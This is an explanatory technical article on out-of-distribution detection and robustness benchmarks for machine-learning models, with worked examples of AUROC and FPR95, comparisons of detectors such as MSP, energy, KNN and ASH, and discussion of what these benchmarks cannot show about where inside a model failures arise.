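# Out-of-distribution detection and robustness benchmarks: what they measure and why they do not show where a model fails

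## Shifted data, failures and the parts of a model

People train a machine-learning model on a fixed collection of examples, then apply it to data that may look quite different. Out-of-distribution detection methods try to recognise each such input as it arrives, so that a person or a fallback system can take over. For robustness benchmarks, researchers collect or create altered inputs with known correct answers and measure how much accuracy a model loses on them. Neither measurement shows which layer or other part of the model went wrong. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, addresses that question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it.

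### How data shift

For example, a supermarket self-checkout has a camera that recognises loose fruit. Its makers trained a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, on photographs from one shop during one summer. If x is a photograph and y is the correct name of the fruit, the training photographs follow some joint distribution p(x, y), and the photographs that arrive after installation follow another, q(x, y). A distribution shift is any difference between the two. A joint distribution factors as either p(x) p(y | x) or p(y) p(x | y), so one can sort shifts by the factor that changes, as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) does.

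Suppose the shop fits yellower lamps. The photographs change, but a photograph of an apple is still labelled "apple", so p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. This is covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons.

In autumn, apples go from a tenth of what customers buy to half. The apples look the same as before, so p(x | y) is constant and only p(y) has changed. Researchers call this label shift, or prior probability shift.

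In concept shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) does not. If the shop decides to sell nectarines under the peach code, the same photograph of a nectarine now has a different correct label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift, because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship between inputs and labels.

Finally, dragon fruit arrives, which is not on the classifier's list of classes. The appearance of new classes like this is also called semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as two independent axes. On this view, the dragon fruit under yellow lamps is far out on both axes.

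A detector gives each photograph one score and flags the photograph when the score passes a threshold, which limits the shifts it can catch. The nectarine photographs are the same as before the change of code, so no score computed from a photograph alone can register the change. The autumn glut of apples shows up only in the proportions across many photographs. That leaves covariate shift and new classes, and the literature disagrees about whether both count as "out-of-distribution" (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a broad detection benchmark, reserves the term for new classes. It treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution (ID), because a model should still classify it as a dog. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) counts brightened and blurred images as OOD too. The broader usage, in which an OOD input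 is any input from a different distribution than the training data, is more convenient for comparing detectors with robustness benchmarks, which consist largely of covariate shift.

Its drawback is that the boundary of the distribution becomes vague. Guérin and colleagues tested an image classifier on brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four, but nothing in the images shows at which factor they leave the distribution.

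### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs, responsible parts

Three questions tend to run together in discussions of model failure. They need different information.

| Question | What an answer requires | At the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input unfamiliar? | The training data, or a summary of them, for comparison | Do the yellow-lit photographs differ from last summer's? |
| Is the output wrong? | The correct answer | Did this pear go through as an apple? |
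| Which part of the model is responsible? | Access to the model's insides, and a way to test the effect of changing them | Which layer turned the pear into an apple? |

A model can produce a good output from an unfamiliar input. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They ran it 1,400 times under seven kinds of shift, including new camera angles, visual noise and reworded instructions. The robot completed its task in 751 runs and failed in 649, so knowing that an input was OOD gave little indication of whether the robot would succeed.

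A classifier can also fail on familiar images. The one that Guérin and colleagues studied misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. Unfamiliarity and failure are independent except when the class is new, because a classifier with no class for dragon fruit cannot label one correctly.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses two labels to distinguish shifted data from failures. An "outlier label" records whether an input is unusual, and is the same for every classifier. A "failure label" records whether a particular classifier got the input wrong, so it can change when engineers retrain the classifier. In the paper's example, a classifier that separates apes from bears receives photographs of an ape breed missing from its training data. The photographs are shifted, but they are failures only if the classifier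 gets them wrong.

Researchers can sometimes identify the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour even when nothing has gone wrong. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found that particular attention heads, small units inside a language model, explain how some very small models use earlier text to predict what comes next. This was useful behaviour on ordinary inputs. Conversely, a supermarket could count mispriced pears for a year without learning which layer of its model caused the errors.

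According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes a similar distinction between monitoring a system's input, its output and its internal picture of the situation. The paper proposes monitoring the internal picture and discarding a prediction if the features on which the landing system relies are absent from its internal representation. This monitor uses information from inside the model, but each result still applies to only one input.

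### Four meanings of "where"

"Where does the model fail?" is an ambiguous question, and papers with similar titles answer different versions of it.

Where a model fails can mean where in the data. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) evaluates slice discovery methods, which search a dataset for coherent groups of inputs on which a model is less accurate than it is overall. For a model that classifies fruit at a checkout, a slice might be photographs of pears in plastic bags. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) give a more serious example, melanoma on darker skin, where classifiers do much worse because the training data contain few such cases. Results like these suggest which photographs to collect next.

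Where a model fails can also mean where in the input. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, review methods that give every pixel its own OOD score, so that a car's software can outline lost cargo on the road. The outline shows where the cargo is but doesn't help explain how the network works.

In a third usage, "where" means a step in a process in which several language models take turns working on a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines a decisive error as an action whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success, and takes the earliest one if there are several. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to read transcripts of failed runs and name the step containing the decisive error. The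 highest accuracy was only about 52% on short transcripts and 39% on long ones.

In the same study, Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as its input, to pick out the faulty step. With one seven-billion-parameter model, the probe was right on 47.6% of the short transcripts, compared with 14.3% for the best method of asking the model directly. Finding the faulty step is easily confused with finding a faulty component in the agents that failed. The probe doesn't identify such a component, because its input comes from the model that reads the transcript afterwards.

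Detection scores and robustness benchmarks leave open the remaining meaning of "where a model fails", which is where in the model the failure arises. Localisation in this sense means identifying the components responsible for a behaviour or a failure. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) states the usual criterion that a unit matters if perturbing it changes the behaviour in question. Applying that criterion requires knowing what the units are.

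### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A deep network is, in the simplest case, a chain of layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers, combines them using its weights (numbers that training has set), applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. If f_ℓ stands for the computation in layer ℓ, then

h_ℓ = f_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}), with h_0 = x.

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to one.

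A component is any part of a model that we can single out, such as a layer, a neuron or a set of weights. Its activations are the numbers it outputs for one input. Activations differ from one photograph to the next, but the weights stay the same. So when the shop changes its lamps and nobody retrains the classifier, only the activations inside the model can change.

In this plain chain each layer's output replaces the one before. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, add instead. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then has two parts. An attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, often called an MLP, works on each token separately. Both add their results to a running total that Elhage and colleagues named the residual stream. Writing a_ℓ and m_ℓ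 for the two contributions of layer ℓ, the total after L layers is

h_L = embedding + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L).

A toy case with two numbers per token shows why this is useful. Let the embedding be (1, 0). The attention part of a single layer adds (0, 2) and the feed-forward part adds (−1, 1), so the total is (0, 3). We can trace each number in the total to its sources, and we can see that the feed-forward part cancelled the 1 that the embedding had put in the first coordinate. Someone who saw only the total would not guess that this coordinate had ever been anything but zero. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads in real transformers cancel earlier contributions in a similar way.

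The attention part divides further into heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the stream, so a single head is a natural candidate for a component. Later layers receive only the sum. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that layer 30 cannot pick out what layer 3 produced unless that information has survived all the additions in between. The paper's own design avoids this by keeping every layer's output separate. The additive form is convenient for localisation because one can list exactly how much each component added. But changing one component's output also changes what later layers compute, so a large entry in the list is only a reason to suspect that component.

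### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

Papers mostly report detection results using two numbers. Suppose the checkout's detector gives each photograph a familiarity score between 0 and 1, such as the highest softmax probability, which is a common choice. Below are invented scores for five photographs taken under the old lamps and five under the new ones, and whether the classifier named the fruit in each correctly.

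| Old lamps (ID): score | Classifier's answer | New lamps (OOD): score | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0.80 | wrong |
| 0.90 | right | 0.60 | right |
| 0.85 | wrong | 0.50 | wrong |
| 0.70 | right | 0.30 | right |
| 0.40 | right | 0.20 | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the old-lamp photographs as positives, there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to compare. The top three ID scores are each higher than all five OOD scores, which accounts for 15 pairs. The ID score of 0.70 is higher than four OOD scores, and 0.40 is higher than two. The positive therefore scores higher in 21 of the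 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.84. A tied pair would count as half.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Accepting four of the five ID photographs here would be only 80%, so the threshold must be low enough to accept all five, which puts it at 0.40. Three of the five OOD photographs score above 0.40, so FPR95 is 60%.

Much of this is due to one apple that scored 0.40. If it had scored 0.65, AUROC would rise from 0.84 to 0.92 and FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%. The two metrics also change by different amounts in real results. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) reported that on one pair of datasets their detector raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%, which looks modest, and cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

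FPR95 is also defined in two ways. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as the positives, as the calculation above does, but Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example of ten photographs, catching all five OOD cases means flagging every photograph that scores 0.80 or lower. That includes two of the five ID photographs, so FPR95 becomes 40%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another while switching between the two definitions without saying so. AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same if one swaps the positives and reverses the sign of the scores.

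AUROC depends on which two groups the scores are used to separate. The same ten scores can be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in 14 of them. AUROC drops to 0.58, barely above chance, though the detector and the photographs are the same. A score can also separate right answers from wrong ones better than it separates two sources of data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, applied the highest softmax probability to a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text. It separated correct from incorrect labels with an AUROC of 96%, but newspaper text from blog text with an AUROC of only 61%.

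## Choosing and scoring an out-of-distribution detector

Many numbers besides the highest softmax probability can serve as a familiarity score. Most of these alternatives also work with an already trained classifier, so researchers call them post-hoc methods. They differ in which of the classifier's numbers they use and whether they also need the training data.

The same notation works for all of them. Let h be the activations of the last hidden layer, usually called the features. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b to produce the logits, f = Wh + b, which are the input to softmax.

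### Softmax and energy

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

MSP(x) = max_i exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j),

and the detector flags x when this falls below the threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed it as a baseline, warned against reading it as the chance that the classifier is right. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average "probability" was 91%. Real digits mostly scored higher still, so MSP separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

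Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the logits without normalising them:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j).

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so detectors usually put the threshold on −E. The full formula includes a temperature, which is set to 1 here so there is nothing to tune. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also notes this advantage.

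The two scores can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose the checkout classifier has classes only for apples, pears and peaches, and is given a pear-shaped apple and then a dragon fruit. The logits in this example are invented.

| Photograph | Logits (apple, pear, peach) | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear-shaped apple | (10, 9, 1) | 0.73 | 10.31 |
| Dragon fruit | (4, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 4.04 |

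For the apple, the exponentials are about 22,026, 8,103 and 3, which add up to 30,132. MSP is 22,026 / 30,132 = 0.73, and the logarithm of the sum is 10.31. For the dragon fruit, the exponentials are 54.6, 1 and 1, so MSP is 54.6 / 56.6 = 0.96 and the logarithm of the sum is 4.04. The dragon fruit is more familiar than the apple by MSP but less familiar by energy.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 6 to all three of the dragon fruit's logits would leave its MSP at 0.96 but raise its negative energy to 10.04. Liu and colleagues express the relationship as

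log MSP(x) = max_i f_i + E(x).

Familiar inputs tend to have a high top logit and a low energy, so the two terms partly cancel. In an example from the same paper, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with energy cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six OOD datasets. Average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six datasets. The case for energy is mainly empirical. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, but the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it does not determine the overall level of the logits, which energy depends on.

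### Distances between features

A second family ignores the outputs and checks whether the features resemble those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector summarises the training features by a mean μ_c for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around those means. Its score is

S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

To use the Mahalanobis detector, engineers run the training images through the classifier once and store the mean of each class's features and the covariance. For each new image, they compute the distance to every class mean and keep the smallest. Because the distance is scaled by the covariance, a deviation counts for more in directions where the training features vary little. If the variance is 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, moving two units from the mean gives a squared distance of 1 along the first axis and 16 along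 the second.

This works best when each class forms a single oval cloud. Suppose the training pears form two groups, green and red. Their mean lies in the empty space between the groups, and an unfamiliar fruit that landed there would get an excellent score. The nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) avoids the problem by comparing a new image with individual training images:

S(x) = −‖z − z_(k)‖, with z = h / ‖h‖,

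where z_(k) is the k-th closest training feature after the same rescaling to length one. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to one odd training image. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tried values from 50 to 1,000.

### Combining features with outputs

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds a pretend class for "none of the above". Principal component analysis first finds the directions along which the training features vary most. If the columns of P are those directions and μ is the centre of the features, the part of h that they leave unexplained has length

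r = ‖(h − μ) − PPᵀ(h − μ)‖.

A constant α, set on the training data, brings r to the same scale as the ordinary logits. The score is then the softmax probability of the pretend class,

exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ_j exp(f_j)),

and a high value means that the input is unfamiliar. With αr = 6, the dragon fruit above would score 0.88 and the pear-shaped apple only 0.01. The same unexplained residual counts for much more when the ordinary logits are weak.

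ReAct and ASH alter the features before computing a score, which is usually energy. ReAct clips every activation at a ceiling c, for instance the 90th percentile of activations on training images, so that h_j becomes min(h_j, c). The idea is that unfamiliar inputs sometimes produce a few very large activations that inflate the logits. ASH sets the smaller activations to zero. One version then multiplies the remaining activations by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the activations before and after pruning.

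For the features (1, 2, 12), ReAct with a ceiling of 4 gives (1, 2, 4). ASH, if it keeps only the largest feature, multiplies 12 by exp(15/12) and gives (0, 0, 41.9). ReAct shrinks the large activation and ASH enlarges it, yet both can improve the energy score. Neither method changes the weights, and the classifier can still predict from the unaltered features.

| Method | What it reads | What it needs from the training data | What there is to tune |
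|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Output probabilities | Nothing | Nothing |
| Energy | Logits | Nothing | Nothing, at temperature 1 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Class means and a covariance matrix | Nothing |
| KNN | Features | A stored feature vector for each image | k |
| ViM | Features and logits | Main directions, centre and α | Number of directions |
| ReAct | Features and last-layer weights | A percentile of the activations | Which percentile |
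| ASH | Features and last-layer weights | Nothing | Share to prune |

Every method also needs some ordinary held-out images to set the threshold. None of the seven requires retraining, but some other detectors do. To reduce overconfidence, for example, LogitNorm trains the classifier on logits rescaled to a fixed length. Outlier exposure adds training images from outside the known classes and trains the classifier to give each known class equal probability on them. Liu and colleagues also used outliers, but trained the network to keep a gap between the energy of outliers and the energy of ID images. That reduced average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure.

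### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol and its results

Researchers tested these detectors on so many different combinations of datasets that their results were hard to compare. Some tuned a detector on the same OOD images they used for the final test. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tested about 40 methods on the same datasets with the same procedure.

It has four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 classes) and its 200-class subset, ImageNet-200. Each comes with "near" and "far" OOD sets. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects. The far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed OOD images that overlapped with the ID classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet.

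ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so it is hard to define which other classes are near. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the OOD sets for the ImageNet benchmarks by how well existing detectors did on them, which makes the near sets harder by construction.

Tests on ImageNet-1K use a pretrained classifier. The evaluation software chooses the detector settings with the highest AUROC on 5,000 ID and 1,763 OOD validation images, and no OOD class appears in both validation and test. It then scores 45,000 ID test images and all the OOD test sets, and averages AUROC separately over the near-OOD and far-OOD groups. For the three smaller benchmarks, the team trained every classifier three times to see how much the results varied.

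These are the AUROC figures, in percent, for the seven methods above. The classifier is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, both convolutional networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
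| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH ranks last on CIFAR-10 but first on ImageNet-1K. KNN leads on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 but scores below plain MSP on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. Seven years after MSP appeared, the best of these methods beat it by only about two points on near-OOD ImageNet images. Augmentation during training helped more. Combining ASH with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image, raised the score on those near-OOD images to 82.2%.

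The ranking of detectors also depends on the architecture. ASH and ReAct did much worse on vision transformers than on the ResNet-50, while a relative form of Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for how unusual an image is overall, did better. The transformers were about five points more accurate at classification but not clearly better at OOD detection.

Full-spectrum detection expands the ID side to include known classes under covariate shift: 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, drawings and other renditions from ImageNet-R, and new photographs from ImageNet-V2. A detector should accept all of these but still flag an animal that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC in this setting, and MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. They were apparently responding to blur and style as well as to new classes.

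Zhang and colleagues consider this a fault because they count such images as ID. But the classifier's accuracy was only 54.4% on the enlarged ID set, compared with 76.2% on the ordinary images, so an ideal full-spectrum detector would accept many images that the classifier gets wrong. At the checkout, accepting an apple under yellow lamps helps only if the classifier still recognises it.

### Rankings under other training recipes

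OpenOOD v1.5 mostly used classifiers trained in a standard way. To examine how much that mattered, Krumpl and colleagues collected 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different recipes and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each, using eight OOD datasets.

Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the accuracy of the standard model, 76.2%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the models below that level had been adversarially trained, on images altered to fool them. Above it, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08, although it had been common to assume that a more accurate classifier gives better OOD detection. Detectors differed widely, however. ReAct's AUROC was much lower on the more accurate models, while that of some other detectors barely fell.

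Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variation in AUROC by source. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%, and the particular pairing of model and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either the model or the detector alone. A detector's average score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on a given classifier.

SCALE, a relative of ASH that rescales the features, had the best average rank across the 56 models. But SCALE, ASH and ReAct all had their best or nearly their best results on the standard model. Training recipes such as MixUp, which uses blends of two images, compress the features and change the activation patterns that these methods rely on. GRAM, which checks how strongly features within a layer occur together, lost only 1.7 points on average relative to the standard model.

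Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also varied the architecture and the training data. They compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, using smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far using distances measured with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, rather than judging by eye.

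On the convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit performed best for near shifts. For larger shifts, scores based on the geometry of the features, such as the distance to a decision boundary, performed best. On the fine-tuned transformers, most of the best methods for mid and far shifts, including ViM, measure the part of the features that a low-dimensional summary does not capture. Merging mid and far shifts here hid which methods performed best on mid shifts.

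Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to choose detectors without any OOD data. They used eight measures of neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier's features to cluster around their class means while those means align with the rows of W. They fitted a simple statistical model on VGG-13 networks, then used it to turn the measures into a shortlist of detectors for each of a set of networks with another convolutional architecture, ResNet-18. They scored each shortlist by its regret, the gap in error between its best detector and the best of all 22.

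For far shifts, the predicted lists had an average regret of 0.50, compared with 2.57 for always using the strongest single detector. But the lists held about eight detectors each, and random lists of that length had a regret of 1.43. More than half of the improvement therefore came from trying about eight detectors instead of one, and someone without OOD data cannot tell which of them is best. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted lists did about as well as random ones.

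### Text without class labels

A model that summarises or translates has no fixed list of classes, so MSP and energy cannot be applied directly. The nearest equivalent is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words it generates. Feature distances are easier to adapt. The usual method averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text and computes the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the average of the training texts.

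Averaging a text's token vectors can remove the information that distinguishes OOD texts from ordinary ones. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give a toy example in *AP-OOD*. Each ordinary text has two tokens, one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups.

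AP-OOD replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. For token vectors z_s and a learned query vector w,

z̄ = Σ_s a_s z_s, where a_s = exp(β wᵀz_s) / Σ_t exp(β wᵀz_t).

The parameter β controls how unequal the weights are, and β = 0 gives the plain average. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the first token of the ordinary text gets a weight of 0.98, and wᵀz̄ is 1.93. Both tokens of the OOD text get a weight of 0.5, and wᵀz̄ is 0, so the two texts are now easy to tell apart.

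The full method learns M such queries and pools all the training tokens in the same way to get a reference vector μ_j for each. The squared distance of a text is

d² = Σ_j (w_jᵀz̄_j − w_jᵀμ_j)².

Training makes this distance small for ordinary texts, and an extra term stops the queries from shrinking to zero. The language model does not change. If examples of unusual text are available, AP-OOD can also learn to give them large distances.

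Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC articles, with texts from other news publishers, online posts and dialogues as OOD inputs. When the detectors used the input's token vectors, average FPR95 was 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance with plain averaging, 27.8% for the best earlier method and 4.7% for AP-OOD. Perplexity did much worse, and its AUROC on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* was 41.7%, which is below chance.

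OOD texts were harder to detect in English-to-French translation. AP-OOD's best average FPR95 was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, so even the better detector accepted most OOD texts. But perplexity was competitive with the distance methods on this task. Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that a sentence has relatively few good translations, so high perplexity suggests unfamiliar input, whereas an ordinary article has many good summaries, so perplexity can be high even when the input is familiar. They describe further obstacles for large language models, whose training data are often secret and so broad that it is unclear what would count as OOD.

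### Agents and detection delay

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose a series of actions. Its actions affect what it observes next, and a fault may begin partway through a run. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) test eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fit the detectors on 30 normal runs, then introduce one of nine faults at step 166 of 500. The faults include noisy sensors, delayed observations and an engine that keeps repeating the same action.

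The strongest detector in the benchmark, PEDM, consists of several networks that predict the next state s_{t+1} from the current state and action. It draws a number of predictions ŝ from them and scores each step by the closest one,

score_t = min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ‖².

A large score means that none of the predictions matched what happened. This can reveal a fault even when every individual state looks normal.

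Mittag and colleagues compare each score after the fault with a score from the same step of a normal run. Otherwise a detector could appear to work only because its scores rise during any run. One detector based on diverging trajectories had an average AUROC of 0.90 without this control and 0.54 with it.

With the control, PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.87, while Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.65. Delayed observations were still difficult for every detector, with a best AUROC of 0.70, because each one is a normal observation that arrives late.

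The benchmark also records detection delay, the number of steps between the start of a fault and the first alarm. If no alarm sounds, the delay counts as 334, the number of steps left in the run. PEDM's average delay was 272 steps. A detector that summarises recent readings by their averages, trends and similar statistics had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.84, but its average delay was only 49 steps. When a fault exaggerated every movement of the spacecraft, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 and a delay of 297 steps, while the other detector had an AUROC of 0.90 and a delay of 27. PEDM was slow because its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal data. A lower threshold would bring earlier alarms but more false ones, and AUROC does not measure this trade-off.

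### What speaks for each choice

MSP is the natural choice when a model's interface returns only probabilities, since energy cannot be recovered from them. It is also good at detecting ordinary mistakes. In the experiments of Krumpl and colleagues, it separated correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 84.8%, compared with 63.2% for KNN and 50.0%, which is chance level, for GRAM. This sensitivity to mistakes is a drawback when the aim is to find new classes. MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. For GRAM, both figures were 89.7%.

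The energy score requires almost no extra computation if the logits are available, and the evidence for it is strongest for convolutional networks under near shifts. For a convolutional ImageNet classifier trained in the standard way, ReAct and ASH have performed better on benchmarks. ReAct adds little computing time, but Zhang and colleagues list ASH and KNN among the methods that can make scoring many times slower.

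If the classifier was trained with heavy augmentation or regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM or relative Mahalanobis distance. KNN has to store features of the training images, which takes memory and may expose private data to an attacker. ViM needs only a compact summary of those features and is a reasonable candidate for a fine-tuned vision transformer.

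Retraining makes the most sense for small classifiers. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm reached an AUROC of 92.3% on near sets and 96.7% on far sets, higher than every post-hoc method. On ImageNet-1K, however, the post-hoc methods were better. Outlier exposure helps mainly when the training outliers resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later. A supermarket that expects exotic fruit could photograph some in advance, but it would learn little from those photos about how the detector handles a dropped glove.

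## Checking what a detection benchmark measures

An AUROC of 0.9 shows that a score separates two sets of inputs, but not which difference between them affects the score. The OOD images may show new classes, but they may also come from a different camera or website. The ID images usually include some that the classifier gets wrong. Any of these factors can raise or lower the AUROC. Several recent studies have examined what affects detection results, and each suggests a check to make before relying on a result.

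### New classes or wrong answers

A supermarket might want a detector to find new kinds of fruit so that staff can add them to the classifier's list, or to catch wrong labels before the customer pays. Papers on OOD detection have often tested whether detectors find new classes, though their stated motive was preventing errors.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set to measure the response to new classes alone, so it differs from ImageNet-1K in its classes and as little as possible in anything else. They took images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, so that both sets would share a collection procedure. They removed any class that includes, or falls under, one of the 1,000 known classes, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, for which the class hierarchy is inconsistent, and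 then spent about 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the known ones. They excluded "aqualung", for example, because nearly every aqualung photograph shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. The set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROC, in percent, for five of the detectors. OpenImage-O is an older OOD set from a different photo collection. In the last column, the task is to separate correctly classified ImageNet images from everything else, including ordinary images that the classifier got wrong.

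| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Wrong answers, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |

ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but fell slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beat MSP by even one point. MSP was best at detecting wrong answers.

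It may seem odd that the maximum logit beats MSP at finding new classes but loses to it at finding wrong answers, because a photograph of a new class counts as a case to flag in both tasks. A small example shows how this can happen. The checkout sees two apples that the classifier names correctly, a pear that it calls an apple, and two dragon fruits. Two detectors rank them from most to least familiar:

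- Detector A: apple, apple, dragon fruit, pear, dragon fruit
- Detector B: apple, pear, apple, dragon fruit, dragon fruit

If the goal is to detect new classes, the apples and the pear should all rank above the dragon fruits. Detector A ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83, and detector B ranks all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0. If the goal is to detect wrong answers, only the apples should rank high, because the model misclassified the pear. A then scores 1.0 and B scores 0.83. Both detectors rank every apple above every dragon fruit, so B does better on new classes only because it ranks the misclassified pear higher than A does.

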